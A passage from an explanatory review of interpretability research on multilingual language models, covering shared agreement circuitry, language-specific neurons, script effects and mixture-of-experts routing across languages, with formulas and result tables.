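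English and Spanish shared less of the mechanism for choosing the verb form. The feed-forward network in layer 17 contributed much more in Spanish than in English, and some of its neurons were specific to languages other than English. The researchers found a similar head that carries grammatical number in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish prediction only for plural subjects. All three models come from one family, and English and Spanish are fairly similar languages.

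### Agreement in 29 languages

Gidi and colleagues extended the question to 29 languages and six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The verb changes form in the tested contrasts in 24 of the languages, but not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. English is in between because only the third-person singular has its own ending.

Every prompt followed the template "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", translated into the language being tested. For example, the Spanish verb *meter* ("to put") becomes *metes* after *tú* ("you") and *meto* after *yo* ("I"). The tokenizer splits these forms into *met* + *es* and *met* + *o*, so the researchers could put *met* in the prompt and have the model predict only the ending.

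To find the heads responsible for the *-es* in *metes*, they patched outputs from the clean *tú* prompt into the corrupted *yo* prompt, one head at a time. They tested four contrasts (I/you, I/he, we/they and he/they) in both directions, using 50 prompts for each contrast.

They scored each head in two ways. Let s(clean) be the model's score, before softmax, for the ending that the clean prompt calls for, and s(corrupted) its score for the other ending. The first measure is

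target-logit recovery = s(clean) in the patched run − s(clean) in the corrupted run

averaged over the prompts. The second uses the gap between the endings, Δ = s(clean) − s(corrupted), also averaged over the prompts:

minimal-pair recovery = (Δ in the patched run − Δ in the corrupted run) / (Δ in the clean run − Δ in the corrupted run)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing to the gap, and 1 means that it restored the gap completely. An example with invented scores shows how the measures differ:

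| Run | Score for *-es* | Score for *-o* | Δ | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (*tú*) | 12 | 8 | 4 | | |
| Corrupted (*yo*) | 7 | 11 | −4 | | |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 9 | 10 | −1 | 2 | 3/8 |
| Corrupted, head B patched | 9 | 13 | −4 | 2 | 0 |

Both heads raise the score for *-es* by 2. Head B raises the score for *-o* just as much, so it doesn't help the model choose between the endings. Only minimal-pair recovery detects this, but it requires two different endings. In Swedish, "I speak" and "he speaks" both use *talar*, so the researchers had to use target-logit recovery, which shows whether a head affects the score of the one correct form.

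The result for each language is a map with one score per head. Gidi and colleagues correlated the maps of each pair of languages within the same model, contrast and direction. They used absolute values, so the comparison covers which heads matter and ignores whether a head helps or hinders.

### How similar the maps are

Among the languages whose verbs change form, the average correlation under minimal-pair recovery was 0.59. The average ranged from 0.50, for changing "they" to "we", to 0.69, for changing "I" to "you", as in the *meter* example. The similarity extended beyond a few closely related languages, but individual comparisons varied widely (standard deviation 0.32).

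Correlations were lower and more variable under target-logit recovery, but languages with changing verbs still resembled one another much more than they resembled the four languages without them. Those four weren't very similar to one another either, even though Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are closely related, so sharing doesn't simply follow language family.

English provides the best test because the operation changes while the language stays the same. In all six models, the English maps were more similar to those of the 24 conjugating languages for contrasts where the English verb changes, such as "I speak" and "he speaks", than for contrasts where it does not. Among the 24 languages, contrasts with a third-person singular had the same average correlation as the others, 0.59, so they are not simply easier to match, at least under minimal-pair recovery.

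Noise could explain some of these differences. Where the verb doesn't change, the clean and corrupted prompts have the same correct answer, so patching has less to restore and the map may be mostly small, random effects. Such effects would lower the correlations even if the circuitry were the same.

The heads' attention patterns provide some independent evidence. The researchers measured where the 20 highest-scoring heads in each setting attended from the last token of the prompt. In languages whose verbs change form, about 29% of the attention went to the pronoun, compared with 18% in the other languages. A head that moves information about the subject to the verb should attend to the pronoun.

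When a head was in the top 20 for two languages, it also distributed its attention similarly in both, with an average similarity of about 0.93. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers divided attention among only three categories (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and "everything else" received about 69% of it. Two heads could have similar totals while attending to quite different words.

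### What the template leaves out

Gidi and colleagues used only verbs whose forms differ in just the last token. They dropped *conocer* ("to know"), for example, because one tokenizer splits *conozco* into *con*, *oz* and *co* but *conoces* into *con* and *oces*. They also kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly. The results therefore describe only successful conjugation of verbs that met the token requirement, and rare or irregular verbs may depend more on language-specific parts.

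The template resembles a line from a grammar book. A model might have a routine for conjugation tables that it uses less in ordinary sentences, where other words can come between the subject and the verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's sentences had words in between, so their English and Spanish results are a useful complement.

The method also covers only attention heads, so it probably misses some of the language-specific computation. In the smaller studies, the clearest differences between languages were in the late feed-forward networks, which help determine the word form.

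In a smaller set of languages, neither larger models nor instruction-tuned ones consistently showed more sharing. But in BLOOM-1b7, the maps generally became more similar between 1,000 and 300,000 training steps, so at least some of the model's shared agreement circuitry developed during training.

### Features for number, gender and tense

Agreement depends on recognising properties such as "plural". In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for features representing these properties in the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B. Llama-3-8B was trained mostly on English, while Aya-23-8B was trained to cover 23 languages.

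For each language and each grammatical property, they trained a simple classifier to detect the property from the model's activations. They then estimated how much each feature influenced the classifier and kept the 32 most influential. For some properties, the sets of features overlapped by up to 50% between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, so a balanced mix of languages does not seem necessary for this kind of sharing.

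When the researchers ablated every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the classifiers' accuracy in Llama 3 fell to an average of 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter of those features lowered accuracy to 64%. The classifiers therefore depend mostly on a small set of widely shared features. The autoencoders learned mainly from English text, so they may have missed features that matter only in other languages.

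The researchers tested whether Llama 3 uses these features when writing. They changed one shared feature for number, gender or tense while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often switched that property in the translation, for example from present to past, and rarely affected the other properties.

This supports a causal role for the features, with some reservations. The researchers judged success with the same classifiers, and for some properties one feature was often not enough. They usually had to set features well above their natural range, choose different strengths for different properties and languages, and accept some nonsensical output. Some features with a large effect on a classifier also had little effect on what the model wrote.

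### Why some languages share more than others

The results so far mostly separate languages that need an operation from those that don't. Languages that share an operation can also perform it in more or less similar ways. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, studied this in 15 languages and four models, though not every language had every construction. They tested verb agreement in number, the choice of "he" or "she" after a name, and sentences such as "I know what she saw", where "what" is the object of "saw".

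For each construction, they searched one language for a single direction a, of length 1, that controls the outcome. Suppose b is the model's state for a sentence about "the man" and s is the matching state for "the men". The intervention is

new state = b + (a·s − a·b)·a

This replaces b's component along a with that of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. If a encodes grammatical number, the model should now prefer "are" to "is". The researchers trained a on one language and applied it to the others.

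Directions from one language worked significantly better in other languages than in two controls, one with a different construction and one with unrelated words in place of the correct answers. They worked less well the more the two languages differed in syntax. This held for all three constructions and at every sentence position the researchers tested. Language families alone did not explain the pattern.

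Shared tokens may contribute to this pattern, but they cannot explain all the transfer, because transfer exceeded the controls even between languages in different scripts. The amount of training text seemed to matter little for two of the constructions. For pronoun choice, languages with more training text showed more transfer in both directions (correlation 0.72), but these correlations come from only 7 to 13 languages.

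Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found less sharing with a more restrictive method. In Gemma-3-4B, they identified the 1% of residual-stream dimensions, across all layers, that best separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For agreement, the English and Russian sets overlapped by 10% and the English and Chinese sets by 2.2%, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Overlap within one language was much higher, so many of these dimensions are language-specific.

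Chinese has no subject-verb agreement, so the Chinese tests covered matches between pronouns and the nouns they refer to, and between nouns and classifiers, the words Chinese puts between a number and a noun. The low overlap may therefore reflect a difference in the grammatical operation as well as in the language. For subject-verb agreement alone, overlap ranged from 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero between Tamil and Breton, and it rose with syntactic similarity across 57 languages.

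The two studies are compatible. A direction can combine many dimensions, each contributing a little, so two languages can use much the same direction even if their most responsive individual dimensions differ.

Together with the results for English, this suggests that languages share attention heads to varying degrees, and that sharing depends more on the grammatical operation than on the language as a whole. Overall similarity between languages cannot explain why English resembles Spanish more in "he speaks" than in "you speak". It may still predict sharing across many languages, because similar languages tend to perform the same operations in similar ways.

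### How a first language shapes the second

The order in which a model learns its languages also affects which neurons it uses for grammar. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on English and one of 15 other languages. English was in the training data from the start or was added after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 training steps. The first language stayed in the data throughout so that the model would not forget it.

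The researchers then looked for units in the attention and feed-forward parts that responded more strongly to grammatical English sentences than to ungrammatical ones. Ablating the top 5% lowered accuracy on English grammar by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. They mainly wanted to know whether models with similar first languages, such as Spanish and French, would use the same units for English.

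When both languages were present from the start, the similarity of the first languages was not significantly related to the overlap of the English grammar units. When English was introduced after 16,000 steps, models whose first languages were further apart shared fewer units, with a correlation of −0.23 after controlling for overlap in untrained models. The correlation strengthened to −0.37 when English was introduced last and each test sentence followed its translation into the first language.

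These correlations are modest and compare English across separate models. They show that an established first language influences which units a model uses for English, but not that the model uses the same units for both languages.

The researchers also used the translated sentences to test which units carry this influence. A preceding translation tended to help the model judge English grammar if its language was similar to English, and to mislead the model if its language was distant. Ablating attention units reduced both effects, most clearly when English came last. Ablating feed-forward units showed no such pattern.

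## Language-specific neurons

In the grammar experiments, English differed most clearly from Chinese and Spanish in the feed-forward layers, which is also where researchers have mostly looked for language-specific parts. Since 2024, they have found small sets of neurons that are active mainly in one language. Switching off such a set often harms the model's performance in that language much more than in others. This seems to be evidence for separate modules, though its strength depends on how researchers pick the neurons and what they measure after switching them off.

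### Finding neurons by their activity

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a method that most later studies use or try to improve on, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It works like the language entropy score for features, but applies to single neurons and leaves the entropy unscaled. For each neuron, the researchers take three steps:

1. They run 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through the model and record p_k, the share of tokens in language k for which the neuron's value is above zero.
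2. They divide each share by the total to get q_k, and compute LAPE = −(q_1 ln q_1 + … + q_n ln q_n).
3. They keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, but drop any neuron that does not exceed a minimum activity in at least one language. A neuron counts as specific to every language in which it passes that threshold.

Suppose a neuron is active on 0.60 of French tokens and 0.02 of both English and Chinese tokens. Dividing by the total, 0.64, gives normalised values of about 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, with an entropy of about 0.28 nats (entropy units based on natural logarithms). A neuron equally active in all three languages would score ln 3, or about 1.10. The threshold in step 3 is necessary because a neuron with activity of 0.006, 0.0002 and 0.0002 would also score 0.28 despite rarely being active. In Llama 2 70B, the threshold was 0.515.

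Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, tested how well each neuron works as a language detector. To score a neuron for French, they averaged its value within each of 3,000 texts, 500 in each of six languages, and ranked the texts from highest to lowest. They then computed the ranking's average precision, which is 1 if all the French texts come first and about 0.17 if the order is random. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons. A very low score means that the neuron's value reliably drops on French text. LAPE would miss such a neuron, because a neuron that is inactive in one language and active in five has high entropy.

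### The picture in 2024

Both methods found few language-specific neurons, mostly near the two ends of the network. In Llama 2 70B, Tang and colleagues identified about 23,000 of the model's 2.29 million neurons as language-specific. The second layer contained about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 about 100 each, and each of the last four layers more than 1,000. English had only 836, while the other six languages had about 5,000 to 6,000 each. In XGLM, a small model, Kojima and colleagues found that no two languages shared more than 5% of their language-specific neurons.

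Tang and colleagues ablated each language's neurons and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10:

| Neurons ablated | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
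| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Performance in each language fell most when its own neurons were ablated, but ablating another language's neurons could also lower it. Ablating the French neurons harmed Spanish nearly as much as ablating the Spanish ones did. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, which Tang and colleagues attributed to shared characters.

Activating the neurons changed the language of the output. Llama 2 70B often answered questions in the wrong language, and raising the neurons for the correct language to their usual level largely fixed this. For Indonesian, the share of answers in the correct language rose from 40% to 99%. Kojima and colleagues set their 2,000 neurons to typical values for a language and let the models write without a prompt. The share of texts in the chosen language rose from 9% to 88% on average in XGLM and from 12%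 to 93% in BLOOM, but only from 15% to 36% in Llama 2 7B.

Llama 2 did better when given a task. When the prompt asked it to translate an English sentence "into a target language" without naming the language, it never chose German. With its German neurons activated, it chose German 66% of the time. The translations were usable, whereas XGLM tended to write just the word "Deutsch". When the prompt named German as the target, activating another language's neurons changed the output language in at most 3% of cases. The neurons therefore influence the choice of language, but a clear instruction can outweigh them. In the one exception, activating the Chinese neurons when the prompt asked for Japanese produced Chinese 96% of the time.

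Tang and colleagues concluded that a model's proficiency in a language is mainly due to this small set of neurons. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, also from 2024, gives them a narrower role and attributes essential understanding and reasoning to neurons that are not language-specific.

### Activity and need

A neuron can be active mainly in Vietnamese without the model needing it for Vietnamese. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, therefore chose neurons by their estimated contribution to the output. Their method starts from the model's output score and passes it backwards through the layers, giving each neuron a share of the credit while keeping the total constant. After repeating this for many inputs in each language, they computed the kurtosis of each neuron's credit:

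kurtosis = (average of (R − μ)⁴) / σ⁴

where R is the neuron's credit for one input, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few inputs give the neuron extreme credit. They selected neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others. This too is only an indirect sign of need, so the real test is what happens after ablation.

They ran that test on Llama 2 7B, using a multiple-choice exam in each language on which guessing gives about 25%:

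| Neurons ablated | English accuracy | Chinese accuracy | Vietnamese accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by LAPE | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| English, chosen by CRANE | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Chinese, chosen by CRANE | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, as control for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

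Ablating the LAPE neurons made almost no difference, so a neuron can be active in a language without being necessary for it. CRANE found neurons that matter more, but the table only partly supports the claim that they are language-specific. Ablating the Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese score to below chance, but it also lowered the English score by more than 10 points. Ablating the Chinese set harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese, and ablating random neurons harmed Chinese more than ablating the Chinese set did. Le and Li describe the specialisation as selective but not exclusive.

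### The full range of a neuron's values

LAPE also discards information because it records only whether a neuron's value is above zero. In many current models, neurons can also take small negative values that affect the output. LAPE would miss a neuron that is above zero in every language but much higher in Japanese, or one that is below zero in every language but has a distinct range in English.

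*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole distribution of a neuron's values in each language. For languages k and m, the overlap is

S(k, m) = ∫ min(f_k(v), f_m(v)) dv

where f_k(v) is the density of the neuron's values v in language k. An overlap of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that they never meet. The method splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least and keeps the neuron if even the closest pair across the divide overlaps little. The smaller group becomes the neuron's language set, which may contain one language or several.

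The researchers tested the neurons by replacing each one's value with its average in the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the new single-language neurons raised the loss on Wikipedia text in their own language 4.9 times as much per neuron as replacing LAPE's neurons did. Other languages were nearly unaffected. As a control, the researchers changed the values of random neurons by an equally large amount, which caused only about 1% of the increase in loss.

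Two findings revise the 2024 results. In Llama-3.1-8B, 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese were also associated with other languages, mostly Japanese, so Chinese had almost no neurons of its own. Replacing the values of 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese substantially raised the loss in both languages. For English, LAPE had found few neurons and none with a measurable effect, but the model has many English neurons whose activations are typically below zero on English text. In steering tests, LAPE's English neurons could switch the output into English in 97% of cases but out of English in only 1%. The below-zero neurons switched it out of English in 75% of cases, which shows that LAPE had found only some of the components that control the choice of English.

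### Script or language

The overlap between Chinese and Japanese suggests that some of these neurons respond to characters rather than languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by rewriting text in Latin letters. A neuron that represents Hindi should be active on Hindi text in both Devanagari and Latin letters.

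LAPE selected largely different neurons for the two scripts. The overlap (shared neurons as a fraction of all neurons in either set) was typically below 0.3. The overlap between the neurons for romanised text and those for English was also close to zero. Shuffling the words in each sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the tokens, had much less effect. In languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap before and after shuffling was often above 0.7. The same pattern appeared in sparse autoencoder features and in larger models that understood romanised text better.

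Many "Hindi neurons" are therefore better described as neurons for Hindi written in Devanagari. That fits the result from multilingual BERT, which could apply what it had learned of Hindi grammar only in the script it was trained on. The neurons' dependence on script also makes them unlikely to hold a separate grammar of Hindi, because neurons for grammar should respond to word order regardless of script.

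Attention heads, as well as neurons, can control script. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reports that patching as few as five attention heads in late layers can change the script of the output, and that the same heads work across unrelated languages and writing systems. Generating non-Latin scripts depends on such compact mechanisms, while control of Latin script is spread more widely through the model.

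### Adding one language and removing another

*Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in four newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Aya Expanse. The language-specific neurons were concentrated in the later layers, without the early peak that Tang and colleagues had found in Llama 2. In Llama-3.1-8B, most were in layers 17–28 of 32. Related languages shared many of their neurons. Swedish and Danish had 290 in common, about three quarters of each language's total.

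To change the output language, the researchers set the input language's neurons to zero and added the target language's average activations to that language's neurons. Earlier methods overwrote the old values, but addition preserves whatever else those neurons were signalling. The researchers tested six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in every combination of input and target language. With the top 5% of neurons, zeroing and adding together succeeded in 55% of cases, compared with 43% for either addition alone or overwriting. An answer counted as a success if an automatic classifier recognised the target language, regardless of the answer's quality.

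Removing languages without adding any revealed an order of preference among the languages the model fell back on. With its English neurons off, Llama-3.1-8B still answered English questions mostly in English, but sometimes in Spanish, French or Russian. With the French neurons also off, the answers that changed language were mainly in Russian. The model could apparently still read the questions and answer them in a different language, although the researchers did not score the content. This is evidence against each language having a self-contained module, because switching off the English module should leave the model unable to read English questions.

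### Whether the neurons help with tasks

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that strengthening a language's neurons did not consistently improve performance in that language. It should have if those neurons contained the language's skills. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on tasks in English, then tested them in lower-scoring languages with the activations of the target language's neurons set to their average or a high value. When the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose by less than one point at best, and many settings made the models worse.

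Tuning the neurons did not help either. Llama's accuracy in Vietnamese was 80.1% after the researchers tuned its Vietnamese neurons, 80.2% after they tuned the English ones and 80.5% without tuning either. Tuning random neurons gave similar results. However, the training examples were all in English, and Vietnamese neurons are seldom active on English text, so they had little to learn from. The researchers also tuned the attention layers in every condition, which may have been enough to learn the task. The result shows that tuning these neurons does not help transfer skills from English, but the experiment did not test what they could learn from Vietnamese text.

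In Mondal and colleagues' tests, setting LAPE's neurons to zero lowered Llama's accuracy at judging sentence pairs by only 0.6 to 1.5 points. On a question-answering task, exact answers fell much further, from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, 38% to 23% in Hindi and 56% to 33% in Chinese. The paper reports that zeroing the neurons raised the loss without much reducing task performance, but these figures support that only for the first task. Judging sentence pairs requires a choice among three labels, while question answering requires the model to write a phrase in the language. The difference would be expected if the neurons matter more for producing a language than for understanding it, though the tasks also differ in difficulty.

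Gurgurov and colleagues found mostly modest improvements when they added to the neurons' activation instead of replacing it and used models that had not been fine-tuned on English tasks. Activating the neurons of the target language or a related one usually helped. Some of the gain in translation could simply come from the models writing in the right language more often. Performance in Hindi and Urdu improved when the researchers activated almost any language's neurons, which is hard to explain if each set of neurons holds the skills of one language.

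### Removing the shared core

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, compared both kinds of damage in the same models. Their main interest was in predicting brain scans, but the first step was to damage six models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. They removed individual weights rather than whole neurons. They fine-tuned each model separately on English, Chinese and French novels and gave every weight an importance score:

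importance = |weight| × (sum of |gradient| over the training steps)

The "core" was the 1% of weights with the highest total importance over the three languages. Each language-specific set was the 1% of weights with the highest scores, where a weight's score was its percentile rank by importance in the target language minus the higher of its ranks in the other two.

Setting the core to zero broke the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so the damaged model did worse than one guessing evenly over its whole vocabulary. The final-layer vectors for the three languages, which normally form distinct clusters, largely merged, and classifiers could recover less information about sentence structure from them in every language. When a language-specific set was removed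 instead, the clusters stayed separate and the model generally still worked, with smaller and more selective impairments. The effects of removing English and French weights overlapped more with each other than with the effects of removing Chinese weights.

The language-specific weights could not keep any of the three languages intact without the core, which rules out a model made up only of separate modules. But the selection rules make the contrast in severity look more meaningful than it is. Core weights had to be important, while language-specific weights only had to be *more* important in one language than in the others. A weight at the 50th percentile in French and the 10th in English and Chinese scores 0.40 for French. A weight at the 99th percentile in French and the 90th in the others scores only 0.09, although French depends on it more.

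The core may also contain weights that the network needs in general but that do nothing specifically linguistic. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) excludes the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity from its ablations because removing them degrades everything the model does. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that general damage to the model could explain part of their results, and that a shared core of important weights need not carry out a single language-neutral procedure.

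Language-specific damage can be severe too. When Armstrong and colleagues ablated the 2% of neurons in Mistral-7B that were most selective for Chinese, the model's loss on Chinese text rose by 8.6 nats more than when they ablated random neurons, which multiplies perplexity by about 5,000. Its loss on English text rose by only 0.01 nats.

### A language switch or a separate procedure

Removing a neuron can raise a model's loss on French text for two different reasons. If the neuron only favours French output, the model may still predict the right content without it but give more probability to English words. The loss would also rise if the model could no longer conjugate French verbs. Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing the model's scores for French words only, as Gidi and colleagues did with the endings of a single verb.

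Tang and colleagues ablated the neurons for Simplified Chinese in Llama 2 70B and asked it, in Chinese, to describe reaching the summit of Everest. It wrote a sensible opening sentence in Traditional characters, repeated it in English, and continued in Traditional characters with fragments of Latin letters inside a word. This looks more like a failure to choose a form of output than a loss of Chinese, because the model kept the subject and much of the language but lost control of the script. Steering supports a similar interpretation. Activating the German neurons made Llama 2 translate a sentence about Machu Picchu into German. Those neurons supply the choice of German, while the rest of the network must supply the meaning and most of the wording.

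Language-specific neurons do more than choose the output, however. Some in Llama 2 are in the first few layers, where they probably help to recognise words. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also reports an effect on a multiple-choice reading test, which requires little writing. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the values of the neurons it identified as specific to one language lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 points in that language and by zero in others. The drop was 22% of the model's margin over guessing, so the model kept most of its reading ability. The best-supported account is that these neurons connect a particular written language to shared processing, at the input and especially at the output.

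Even a highly selective neuron may have other uses. A network has more features to represent than neurons, so training tends to spread each feature over several neurons and use each neuron in several features. This causes little confusion if the features seldom occur together, and most text is in only one language. A neuron could help with French spelling in French text and with something unrelated on the 2% of English tokens where it is active. LAPE would give it a low score no matter how important those English tokens were.

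Armstrong and colleagues found signs of such multiple uses when they tested maths problems written in English. Ablating the neurons selective for computer code lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than ablating random neurons in all three models they tested. Ablating the Spanish neurons made little difference. Ablating the Chinese neurons also made little difference in two models, but it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 10 points. They suggest that Llama's training data contained more Chinese maths, but this is a guess. Whatever the cause, neurons with the same label have different functions in different models.

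Selective damage alone does not prove that a language has its own module, because losing only that language's input or output parts would do the same damage in a network with a language-neutral core. The search methods add to the problem by picking the most selective neurons out of hundreds of thousands. LAPE, for example, starts from the lowest-scoring 1% whether or not those neurons differ sharply from the rest. But when Armstrong and colleagues applied the same method to languages and school subjects, they found strongly selective neurons only for languages and code. No neuron had more than 60% of its activity in one subject, although a simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's activations with over 85% accuracy. Language-specific neurons are therefore a real property of these models, not just a product of the search.

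A set of French neurons would count as a separate procedure only if it carried out a whole task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, while another set did the same task for Spanish. Ablating the French set should then remove agreement in French, even when the model only has to choose between two French endings. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's result in Gemma 2B is evidence against separate procedures for at least one step, since the signal for a plural subject in English also worked in Spanish.

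## Separate modules by design: expert routing and language adapters

To find language-specific neurons, researchers have to search layers that process every token with the same weights. Some architectures make the division of work easier to see. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few parts of each layer run on a given token, and researchers can record which ones. In other designs, developers assign parts of the network to languages before training starts, partly to reduce competition between languages for parameters.

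### How a router chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of the usual one. All tokens still pass through the same attention heads. For each token, the layer takes three steps:

1. A router scores every expert. The scores are W·h, where h is the token's vector and W is a matrix that the model learns in training.
2. The layer runs only the K experts with the highest scores.
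3. It converts those scores into weights with softmax and adds up the experts' outputs in proportion to the weights.

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and K is 2. The layer runs the first two and weights their outputs by 0.73 and 0.27. OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 64 experts in each layer and runs 8 of them per token. The router receives no label for the text's language. Developers often add a load-balancing penalty to the training objective to discourage the router from overusing a few experts.

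### Measuring how similarly two languages are routed

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared how models route English sentences and their translations into 12 languages. Words in different languages don't match one to one, so the researchers averaged the router's weights over all the tokens in a sentence. This gave them the share of weight that each expert received, p for the English sentence and q for its translation. They compared the two with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

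JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) over the experts. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sentences have no expert in common. If the English weight is split equally between experts A and B, and the French weight equally between A and C, the divergence is 0.5. Routing becomes more concentrated in later layers, so the researchers adjusted the measure to make layers comparable.

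Averaging discards information about which tokens went to which expert. If the router sent English nouns to expert A and English verbs to expert B, and did the reverse for French, the divergence could still be 0.

### Convergence in the middle layers

Bandarkar and colleagues studied OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and GPT-OSS-20B. Routing for other languages generally diverged from routing for English in the early and late layers and converged with it in the middle ones. Phi-3.5-MoE followed this pattern only from its third layer onwards. In OLMoE, which has poor multilingual abilities, French and Chinese followed the pattern but most other languages did not.

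The models also scored higher on a reading test in languages that they routed more like English. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between accuracy and divergence from English routing was between −0.80 and −0.95. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was weaker, between −0.40 and −0.60.

To test whether routing affects performance, the researchers identified experts that were active much more often on English maths or medical text than on general English text. They then raised those experts' router scores in the middle layers while the models answered questions in other languages. Depending on the model and task, they added half a standard deviation to the score or raised it to the top. The maths test, MGSM, had 250 problems per language, and the medical test had 420 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy outside English rose in every case:

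| Model | Maths, unsteered | Maths, steered | Medicine, unsteered | Medicine, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% | 78.0% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 71.5% | 63.8% | 64.5% |

Steering slightly lowered accuracy on the English maths problems in all three models. Using the maths experts more therefore does not help in itself, which fits the view that the other languages had been using them too little. Steering layers just outside the middle region worsened performance. Results varied widely by language, from a gain of 9.6 points for Swahili maths in GPT-OSS-20B to a loss of 4.4 points for Thai maths in Qwen3.

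The researchers tuned the method for each model, which may account for part of these small gains. *RA-MoE* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of steering on OLMoE and two other models, with three tasks and six languages. Average accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, so steering alone is weak evidence that routing holds other languages back.

### Switching off a language's experts

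Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B and tested what the language-specific experts do. They called an expert exclusive to a language if it was among that language's most used experts and the language accounted for most of its use. They then gave the model maths problems in a language while preventing the router from choosing that language's exclusive experts at one depth at a time.

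| Layers where exclusive experts were blocked | Accuracy, average of 8 languages | Accuracy, Swahili | Accuracy, French | French answers written in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 54.8% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Early | 73.1% | 6.8% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 48.0% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Late | 78.4% | 20.4% | 88.0% | 3.6% |

Blocking the model's early Swahili experts caused it to misread the problems. When its late French experts were blocked, it solved the French problems as well as before but almost never answered in French, so those experts evidently control the output language and contribute little to the reasoning. Blocking one language's experts had little effect on the other languages.

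The small effect of blocking exclusive experts in the middle layers is less informative than it looks. Those layers have the fewest exclusive experts, so blocking them removed less of the network.

Chen and colleagues also steered the middle layers, using a different set of maths problems. Steering towards experts associated with English raised average accuracy in six other languages from 80.8% to 82.7%, though Swahili accounted for nearly two thirds of the gain. Steering towards experts associated with Chinese raised it to 81.5%. Accuracy in Japanese improved slightly with steering towards the Chinese experts but not towards the English ones, so English is not always the most useful language to steer towards.

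### The same experts for the same maths

If the middle layers are organised by task, maths problems in different languages should activate the same experts. Deng and colleagues tested this in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 experts to choose from in each layer. In each middle layer, they selected the eight experts whose use rose most on maths problems, separately for English, Chinese and Spanish. The overlap between two languages (shared experts divided by all experts in either set) averaged 0.458, or about five of the eight experts. The overlap between maths and general-knowledge questions, both in English, was 0.054, slightly below the 0.071 expected by chance.

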